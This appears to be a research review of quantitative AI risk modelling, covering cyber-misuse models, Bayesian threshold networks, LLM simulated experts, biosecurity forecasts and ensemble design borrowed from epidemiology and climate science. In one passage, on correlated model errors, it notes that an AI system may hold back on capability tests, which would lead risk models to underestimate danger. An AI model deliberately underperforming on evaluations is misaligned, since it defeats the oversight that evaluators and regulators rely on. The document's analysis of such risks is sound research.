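The expected harm triples even though no factor grows by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the expected harm is typically off by a factor of 4. If one misjudgment pushes all four in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 16. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

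To carry the uncertainty through to the total, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a linear pool of the experts' views. Each product uses one expert's values because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one factor may expect the same for the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves two factors unchanged and another thinks it triples both. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. Picking a new expert for each factor would give 1, 3, 3 or 9, which average 4.

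The method can underestimate or overestimate risk. It treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers, and it leaves out attack routes that nobody listed. The experts' ranges also describe average harm, so they probably understate rare disasters. On the other hand, SaferAI's cyber models assume that defenders do not improve and that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI system.

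To test whether a reviewer would catch bad inputs, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and it cannot show that the other nine probabilities were right.

### Asking whether risk has crossed a threshold

AI companies have promised extra precautions once their systems become dangerous enough, but most define that point by what a system can do, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such phrases with probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. The network gives probabilities for each quantity under every combination of its causes.

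The case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. Suppose a regulator will act if there is more than a 25% chance that an AI system pushes the harm from phishing above a set limit. The regulator initially believes there is a 20% chance that the system helps criminals a lot. If the system does, there is a 60% chance that harm exceeds the limit, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance, so the overall chance is 16%.

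The system then passes a test that 90% of very helpful systems pass, but 30% of others. The chance that it is very helpful rises to 43%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 29%, so the regulator should act. If email companies introduce a filter that lowers the 60% to 20%, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to 11% and the regulator can wait.

Murray and colleagues also combine their factors in a Bayesian network, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they estimate. SaferAI's models estimate how much harm to expect, while a threshold network estimates the chance that the harm is unacceptable. Knowing one may not be enough to work out the other. Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, which exceeds a limit of $50 million on expected harm. But the chance that damage exceeds $50 million in any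 one year is only 1%. The ranges from SaferAI's simulations describe uncertainty about expected harm, so a regulator with a limit on actual yearly damage would need a further calculation.

Large Bayesian networks are hard to build because they can require so many probabilities. A yes-or-no quantity with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it difficult to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

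### Human and simulated experts

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine cyber risk models with SaferAI's method. A single model could require 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the same model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals demand payment for locked or stolen data. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate AI's effect while playing five different security specialists.

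On the ransomware model, these simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the simulated experts put attackers, attempts and damage each at half the human figure, their estimate of total harm would be one eighth as large. The humans' estimates of how much AI increased the total harm were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as high.

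The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Some of the simulated experts' estimates fell as the imagined AI system became more capable, which makes little sense because the more capable system could do everything the less capable one could. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

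For the other eight models, the team had only the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect. Across the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For open-ended quantities, the method calculates the mean from the ends of the range and the best guess:

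mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range of 2 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.7. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to 5–20, the mean drops to 12.2. Expected harm then falls by about half, even though the expert thought AI would help the attackers. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

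### Why several AI systems can share an error

Adding simulated experts costs little, but five roles played by one AI system provide little more than one opinion. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the first round, different roles played by the same system gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same role played by different systems gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between systems was still 4.4 points.

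Using two systems did not prevent a shared mistake. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The researchers wanted to know how AI would change the $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each system multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Claude Opus 4.1's answers started close to the median and rose to 1.7 times that for the most capable AI. Multiplying by 30% lowers an estimate by 70%, which is also the largest gap in SaferAI's study, so the same misreading may explain part of that gap.

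AI systems from different companies learn from much of the same text, and in an exercise like this they also receive the same briefing. This overlap may also explain a result from Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the 2019 ice-sheet panel. For 2050 under strong warming, two AI systems each gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm, while the human median was 120 mm. Nobody knows yet which is closer, and the agreement between the two systems does little to settle it.

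The systems did better on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how often a particular AI system would succeed at hacking tests, given other systems' results. The forecasting systems' average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other systems' results. However, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Human panels are also an imperfect standard. In an earlier malware study, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on the same questions, and GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them.

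### A conditional forecast of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute studied biological misuse more directly. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under stated conditions, much as a scenario hub does. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

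| Condition | Annual risk | Equivalent to once in |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

The safeguards are protections against users tricking AI systems into giving harmful help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. By these medians, the two together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

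The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may not measure the risk that skill in virology would cause. Someone who learns that AI has passed the test also learns that AI is progressing quickly, and may raise their forecast for that reason. Similarly, a world that adopts both safeguards may be more careful in other ways, which could also lower the forecast.

AI met the first condition by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. A panelist who shared both medians could have given the condition at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is the full 0.3%. That panelist should now forecast 1.5%, unless passing the test is a weaker sign of practical danger than the experts assumed. It may be, since AI passed years earlier than most of them expected.

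Respondents estimated the overall risk directly, so they could allow for routes to an epidemic that no modeller would have listed. But their answers do not show, as a causal model would, whether they expected more attempts, more successes or more deaths per success.

### The proposal to keep several risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a joint paper by builders of SaferAI's models and builders of the threshold network, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It recommends keeping several risk models instead of looking for a single best one. A regulator checking whether risk has crossed a limit may need a different model from a regulator who is choosing between safeguards. Comparing models with different structures also shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

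They suggest averaging the models' results, and describe Bayesian model averaging as the approach taken in climate science and epidemiology. It sets the weights by

weight of a model ∝ initial probability of the model × probability the model gave to the data

Some climate researchers use this method, but the best-known projects in epidemic forecasting and climate science do not. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub mostly used an equally weighted median, and the Scenario Modeling Hub used a trimmed linear pool. The IPCC adjusted its temperature projections using past warming and other evidence, and published the contested sea-level projections separately. The two works Jackson and colleagues cite are a 1999 statistics tutorial and a 2005 paper on weather forecasting.

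Bayesian model averaging needs observed outcomes to update its weights, and weather forecasters get new ones every day. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one assigns 20% more probability than the other to each week's outcome. It will have 86% of the weight after 10 weeks and more than 99.9% after 50, even if both models are poor. With no outcomes, the weights never change, and equal starting weights produce an ordinary linear pool. Misuse models have almost no outcomes, so for now the method would only return the weights someone chose at the start.

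Jackson and colleagues also write that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions produce similar estimates. As with climate models, this holds only if the models' errors are largely independent. Several models built with SaferAI's current method would not meet this condition, because they would use the same formula, the same few hacking tests and often the same simulated experts.

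Murray and colleagues note that an AI system may do worse in tests than it could, either because the testers failed to bring out its full ability or because it held back. Every model that relies on those tests would then underestimate the risk. A model based on human estimates and another based on records of real attacks would have less in common than two models that rely on the same tests, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

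### Agreement on rankings

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement among models on which safeguards work best may matter more for decisions than accurate totals, but they do not test this idea on models of AI misuse. The COVID-19 pilot, in which every model ranked immediate reopening last, is a good precedent.

When models multiply the same factors, some of this agreement is automatic. In such models, halving the chance of success always prevents more harm than cutting attempts by 30%, whether the total harm is $20 million or $20 billion. They will agree on this even if criminals would respond to a lower success rate by making more attempts.

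When safeguards apply to different attacks, their ranking depends on how much harm each attack causes. In an invented example, one safeguard halves the harm from phishing and another cuts the harm from ransomware by 40%.

| | Harm from phishing | Harm from ransomware | Saved by phishing safeguard | Saved by ransomware safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $60 million | $40 million | $30 million | $16 million |
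| Model 2 | $20 million | $100 million | $10 million | $40 million |

The two models give similar totals, $100 million and $120 million, but rank the safeguards in opposite orders. Even when models agree on a ranking, it doesn't show whether the best safeguard is worth its cost. A $10 million measure that prevents 20% of the harm pays for itself if the total is $100 million, but not if it is $20 million. Regulators who set a limit on total risk also need the total. Workshop participants warned that current models may give only a lower bound because they cover a fraction of the possible attacks.

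### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very low estimate of risk raises another problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

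Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported one.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds, in the background theory, the model and the calculations:

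P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate if the theory is) × P(calculations are correct)

If these probabilities are 99.9%, 95% and 99%, the argument has a 6% chance of being flawed, mostly because the model may be wrong. That risk is structural uncertainty, but the formula also covers simple mistakes, such as the confusion of units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

The next table applies the first formula to several calculated risks. The last two rows use invented inputs to represent a poorly tested model.

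| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 20% | 5% | 1.24% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 17% |

The possibility of a flaw accounts for most of the first estimate, makes no practical difference to the second, and lowers the risk in the last row. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw can generally push an estimate in either direction, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

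The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, because the calculation doesn't help estimate it. In the third row, changing the guess for that risk from 5% to 0.5% lowers the overall risk from 1.24% to 0.34%.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to fears that the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument. The claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it, so the argument applies mainly to the lowest AI estimates, such as the superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction by 2030.

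A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the problem. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the possibility of flaws adds 1 in a billion to the total risk. But if the second argument is flawed in 1 in 10 of the cases where the first is, the added risk is 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times as much.

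## What the cases share and what an AI comparison would need

The surest way to find a flaw in a model is to compare its forecasts with what happens, and the nine cases differ greatly in how often that was possible.

| Case | Resolved outcomes | Horizon | Common target | Combination rule | Basis for weights | Known dependence between models | Can the forecast change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
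| Influenza and Ebola challenges | Weekly, by state or region; simulated for Ebola | 1 to 4 weeks, or one season | Yes | Linear pool, mean or median | Equal, or past accuracy | Some entries were mixtures of others | Slightly for influenza; not in a simulation |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Weekly, by state | 1 to 4 weeks | Yes | Median | Equal; past accuracy for deaths | Correlation of about 0.60 between case errors | Yes |
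| COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub | 292 weeks close to a scenario | 12 to 52 weeks | Yes, under set conditions | Trimmed linear pool | Equal | Shared assumptions, such as lasting immunity | Yes |
| Climate model intercomparison | Past climate only | Up to 2100 | Yes, under set emissions | Plain or weighted mean | Equal, or fit to past climate and independence | Shared code | Yes, by changing emissions |
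| Climate sensitivity | None | No date | Yes | Multiplied likelihoods | Width of each likelihood | A few shared errors | No |
| Ice-sheet panel | 16 calibration questions | 2100 and beyond | Yes, at set temperatures | Linear pool | Answers to calibration questions | Not measured | Only through temperature, which was fixed |
| AI timeline models | None for the main milestones | Months to decades | Rarely | Linear pool, then judgment | Authors' judgment | Same data, people and model of progress | Yes |
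| Panels on AI catastrophe | 38 short-run questions, none on catastrophe | Up to 2100 | Yes, within a panel | Median | Equal | Shared communities | Yes |
| AI misuse models | Almost none | One year | Rarely | Linear pool of experts | Equal | Same formula, tests and simulated experts | Yes |

### Where combining helped

In the first three cases, forecasters answered the same questions repeatedly and soon learned the answers, so researchers could show that the combined forecast was more accurate over time than most of its members, mainly because it avoided the worst results.

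Repeated scoring doesn't guarantee a good ensemble, though. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* reports that a simple historical average of West Nile virus cases in the United States beat most of the models and their ensemble. The COVID-19 hub's case forecasts failed at turning points because most models erred in the same direction. Combining models helps when their errors partly cancel, and it takes many outcomes to show that they do.

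Climate scientists can't yet observe the climate of 2100, so they tested the weights they gave their models on simulated futures. The organisers of the ice-sheet panel tested their experts on questions with known answers. Both tests are useful only if skill at the substitute task carries over to the real one.

Combining forecasts has been tested directly in one of the AI cases, the 2022 tournament. On its 38 short-run questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. That is a good reason to take the median on similar questions, but it is little evidence that the median forecast for extinction by 2100 is accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the questions that resolve in 2030 to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk.

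Under the Brier score, a linear pool is guaranteed to do at least as well as the average of its members, but this doesn't show that the pooled figure is close to the truth. If one model puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 2%, their pool of 1.05% will beat their average score by 0.00009 every year, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. The gain would be the same even if the true risk were 10%.

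### The value of a quiet year

Outcomes can in principle show which of those two models is better, but only very slowly. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% under the first model and 98% under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. After n quiet years,

preference for the 0.1% model = (0.999 ÷ 0.98)ⁿ

A tenfold preference therefore takes ln(10) ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.98) years, which is about 120.

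| Quiet years | Preference for the 0.1% model | Its probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 36 | 2 | 67% |
| 120 | 10 | 91% |

A catastrophe would favour the 2% model by 20 to 1 in a single year, but by then the forecast would be too late to help. For small risks, the number of years needed is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between the two annual probabilities. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 2,300 years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, for a similar reason, that a track record can identify good judges of tiny risks.

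The calculation also assumes a constant risk. If the second model's estimate instead starts at 0.1% and rises to 2% only once AI can do its own research, the quiet years before then favour neither model.

Epidemic hubs get around the shortage of time by scoring forecasts for many places at once. If a harm could occur independently in 50 places, it would take 2.4 years to observe 120 place-years. Misuse modellers could similarly count ransomware losses by country or industry, although a new AI tool would probably affect many of them together. The method doesn't work for a global catastrophe, because there is only one place to observe.

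### Precursors that separate the models

The scoring must therefore rely on precursors, earlier events that the models also forecast. Suppose the 0.1% model gives some precursor a 10% chance this year and the 2% model gives it 40%. The odds shift fourfold towards the second model if the precursor happens, and 1.5-fold towards the first if it doesn't. When the first model is right, about ten such questions would on average favour it tenfold, which would otherwise take 120 years.

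This works only if the answers are largely independent, unlike the tournament's four AI results. The models must also give the precursor different probabilities. If both give it a 40% chance, seeing it happen doesn't change the odds between them, however dramatic the event is.

In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so observing this one precursor would remove most of the disagreement between them.

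The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Accurate forecasts of the pace of AI research therefore might not support a forecaster's views on its consequences. The figures are rough because the survey had only 18 participants, but the same difficulty arose in the Institute's 2023 study of concerned experts and skeptics.

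Benchmark scores, the most convenient precursors, have a similar weakness, because people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did find that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But according to Epoch AI, disagreement about what benchmarks measure is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland's timelines and Ege Erdil's much longer ones. Scoring the two on benchmarks might therefore not resolve their main dispute. They would learn more from a question about how much AI speeds up real work.

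### Existing attempts

Several groups have already built parts of a comparison project for AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks hundreds of people the same questions, keeps their answers and scores them when it can. Its fourth survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, focuses on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. But the panel collects judgments, and panelists don't need an explicit model that others can rerun with different assumptions.

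The AI Futures Project invited forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion for 2026, which gave forecasters a shared set of near-term targets. Its members had earlier combined two explicit models in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. One extended METR's time horizons, and the other started from a research benchmark and estimated the remaining gaps. They then adjusted for influences outside both models, such as geopolitics. The models differed in structure, but the same team built them.

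*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) argues that forecasts are scattered across blog posts and that readers often can't tell which piece of evidence caused which change. It proposes a shared repository where each forecaster would keep a file with a distribution for an agreed milestone and record a reason for every revision. Git, the version-control software programmers use, would preserve the old versions. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that having many forecasters on one platform would make comparison convenient, and agreed to consider more frequent updates, but was wary of committing to extra work.

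Epidemiologists have free software for most of this. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of standards and tools that grew out of the COVID-19 hubs. An organiser writes a file that specifies what to forecast, how far ahead, when each round opens and what format teams must use. The software checks submissions against that file, then stores, combines and scores them. *modelimportance* (2026) counts 31 hubs as of March 2026, including some for development and training. Kerr and colleagues say the tools are general enough for other fields.

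### Milestones and resolution rules

An AI project would start with a few targets that all teams forecast, as FluSight did. Four candidates illustrate the choices.

| Possible target | Who would settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each quarter | Epoch AI, from its published index | Companies can train for the benchmarks behind it |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, each quarter | METR, from its published results | METR's current tasks can't measure very long horizons reliably |
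| How much AI speeds up research at a leading company, each quarter | Outside assessors who ask the same questions each time | Much of the evidence is confidential |
| Arrival of an automated coder | A panel that applies a written test | Nobody can directly observe which loss a company would prefer |

The first three would produce 12 outcomes a year. One-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 50 states produce about 2,600 a year. An AI project would therefore learn much more slowly than an epidemic hub, even with good precursors.

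Clear rules are hard to write. To define a threefold acceleration, METR asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018, with a hypothetical expert panel judging when two systems were equally capable. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently. Participants in the COVID-19 reopening pilot also interpreted "days closed" differently, and the pilot resolved this with a practice round and a discussion, which an AI project could copy.

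Companies can also game fixed targets. Once investors or regulators watch a benchmark, companies have a reason to train for it, which worried participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe. Keeping some test tasks secret would help, as would using targets from several sources. Forecasters can also game a project's scoring rule, as they could with the multibin score in the influenza challenge. A proper score removes that incentive unless the organisers offer a large prize for first place only, in which case a forecaster may do better by taking an extreme position that nobody else holds.

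### Quantiles and baselines

For a quantity such as an index score, each team would submit quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts this way, which let it combine and score forecasts from very different models. Dates need a different format because some milestones may never arrive. A team that gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 can't report a 90th percentile date before then, but it can state the chance of arrival by 2028, 2030 or 2040.

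Since 2023, FluSight has also asked for the probabilities of five categories, from a large decrease in hospital admissions to a large increase. An AI project could likewise ask for the probabilities that growth in the index will slow, hold steady or accelerate over the next year. Models with strong research feedback should produce different probabilities from models without it, which would help to tell the two kinds apart.

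Detailed formats can create false precision, because a team with little evidence can fill in 23 quantiles as easily as a team with a great deal, and the resulting charts look equally authoritative. The COVID-19 hub asked for only seven quantiles for cases, and an AI project would hardly need more. Its organisers could also publish how often past intervals contained the outcome next to each new forecast, although with 12 outcomes a year it would take several years to tell whether a good record was due to luck.

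The organisers would also have to choose a scale for scoring. Suppose a forecast of the time horizon is half the true value. If the true horizon is 10 hours, the error is 5 hours, but if it is 1,000 hours, the error is 500. Scoring in hours would therefore make the later forecasts far outweigh the earlier ones. Scoring in doublings would count both errors equally, because each forecast is one doubling too low.

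Every score needs a baseline. Most COVID-19 case models did worse than a "no change" forecast at the state level, and the 2022 tournament's median forecast did not beat a simple extrapolation of trends. For AI, the obvious baseline is a forecast that the recent trend will continue, but METR's time horizon doubled faster in 2025 than over the longer record, so a model might beat a forecast based on one trend but not the other. The organisers could include both baselines, along with "no change", and set the rules before the first round.

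### Scenarios for compute and regulation

Some of the disagreement between AI forecasts comes from unstated assumptions about policy, as the AI Futures Project found among its own members. The Scenario Modeling Hub's design would make these assumptions explicit. There would be four scenarios, in which companies' computing power either keeps growing at the recent rate or grows half as fast, and governments either impose no new limits or require a slowdown from a stated date.

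The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub shows how much preparation this can take. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes workshops held about every two weeks from March to June 2022, where modellers and public health officials wrote four scenarios together and agreed on key assumptions shared by all the models. Nine teams took part over the year.

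At that pace, an AI scenario could be out of date before anyone used it. *We need Git for AI Timelines* notes that Anthropic announced its Mythos model five days after the AI Futures Project's April update, and argues that the announcement undermined some of the update's inputs. Participants in the workshop on AI risk models generally thought that updates should be triggered by major new evidence, not by the calendar alone. An AI project could hold a round every quarter and add one after a major event.

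A harder problem is that only one of the four futures can happen, and the forecasts may influence which one. *Collaborative hubs*, by Reich, Lessler and colleagues, lists this influence as one reason pandemic forecasts are reliable only a short way ahead, since governments may change their measures in response. If an alarming AI forecast led to a slowdown, teams would have to rerun their models with the policies governments had adopted, so the project should store the models' code as well as their output.

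### An open archive and declared inputs

The project would keep a time-stamped archive like the COVID-19 hub's. Most AI forecasts are already public, so an archive would mainly add a common format and a reliable date for each forecast.

Open forecasts make herding easier, however, and AI forecasters already influence one another. An AI project could keep submissions sealed until each round closes. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the organisers also removed the groups' names before showing the first results, so that nobody would defer to a famous team. Anonymity would be harder to preserve among a dozen AI forecasters who know each other's views.

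A separate objection to openness applies to misuse models, because a detailed account of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker. The workshop's participants suggested publishing the higher-level findings and sharing the sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.

Each team would also declare what its model shares with others. Hubs already collect a description of every model, and climate scientists have used shared code and similar output to work out how models are related. AI teams could state whether their model uses METR's time horizons, surveys of company employees or another team's code, and whose forecasts they had read before choosing their inputs.

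Such declarations may explain less than one would hope. In the reopening pilot, all 16 groups completed a detailed checklist of their models' structure and assumptions, but the organisers found no obvious features that accounted for the differences between projections. Even when two groups declare that their models use the same data, researchers need a record of the models' errors to tell how much this matters.

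### Equal weights by family

Until such a record exists, the simplest way to guard against double counting is to give each family of related models the same total weight, as some climate scientists do. The reopening pilot gave each research group equal weight, and the one group that submitted two models had its weight split between them.

Recent evidence from epidemics gives little support to weighting models by family. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built ensembles from every eligible combination of models that had forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in five European countries. Ensembles that mixed mechanistic and statistical models did not clearly beat ensembles of a single type. Becker and colleagues caution that their data included no near-identical models, so they could not rule out that such models do harm. AI timeline models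 that share an author or a code base may be much more alike than the epidemic models were. The main evidence for family weights therefore comes from climate science, where near-identical models are common.

Someone must also decide what counts as a family, and a team could gain influence by entering variants of one model separately. The organisers would need the power to merge families when the declarations, or later the errors, show that they are closely related.

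An AI project should hold off on weighting models by accuracy. Becker and colleagues also selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks and compared them with the median of all available models. Over a year of weekly forecasts, the selected models did not consistently do better. An AI project with a dozen outcomes a year would have even less data for judging models. It could still publish each model's contribution to the ensemble's accuracy, which *modelimportance* calculates even when teams miss some rounds.

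Becker and colleagues recommend an unweighted median, which is reasonable within a family of models, but families that represent rival theories of AI progress are better combined in a linear pool.

### Contested mechanisms

Some disagreements between models are too large to average. The IPCC kept ice-cliff collapse out of its main sea-level projections and published a separate range that allowed for it. The strength of the feedback from automated research is the obvious candidate for this treatment in AI forecasting. If the models give a milestone an 80% chance by 2030 with strong feedback and 25% without it, the project would publish both numbers. Readers could then apply their own view of the feedback, and those without one would know that the forecast depends on it.

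Almost every part of an AI forecast is contested, however, and just three disputed yes-or-no mechanisms would produce eight sets of results. The organisers would have to limit separate results to mechanisms that change the answer greatly and have no agreed probability. They should also stop separating the results once measurements start to settle the question, as METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic may be starting to do. Some readers will take whichever number they prefer, or look only at the main one, as Willy Aspinall feared planners would do with the IPCC's "likely" range.

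Probabilities of catastrophe belong in this separate part of the project. Teams could state them conditionally, for example as the chance of a catastrophe within ten years of an automated coder's arrival, with and without specified safeguards. The organisers would archive the answers but not rank teams by them, because until a catastrophe occurred the ranking would mostly reflect who gave the lowest number.

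### Modellers, money and independence

An AI comparison would need several teams. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, found that influenza and COVID-19 ensembles need more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that further models bring diminishing gains. Becker and colleagues recommend about four to six. There may be just enough models of AI timelines to reach that number, but several share authors or data. For AI misuse, Jackson and colleagues compare two leading approaches, whose builders now write papers together. AI systems could write more models with little effort, but these might share each other's errors.

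The best published figure for the work involved comes from the reopening pilot, where the median group spent 64 hours on its model and the middle half spent between 40 and 100. One of the 16 groups spent 1,000 hours. The work was mostly unfunded. The groups produced first results after about a month and final results a month later.

At 64 hours per team per round, six AI teams working on four rounds a year would need about 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. Later rounds should take less time because the models would already exist. This excludes the organisers' work, and Kerr and colleagues warn that a new hub can have high start-up costs even with free software. The outside assessments of AI companies would probably cost far more than the forecasting, since METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce one estimate.

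Funders should not influence the results. Participants in the AI risk workshop liked the idea of a body like the IPCC that would assess independently built models and report on them. But they noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and they expected AI companies to have the same preference. They also thought that an organisation that sells services to AI developers should not audit them later. An AI project would still depend on those companies for much of its data, including data on the research speedup, where its models differ most.
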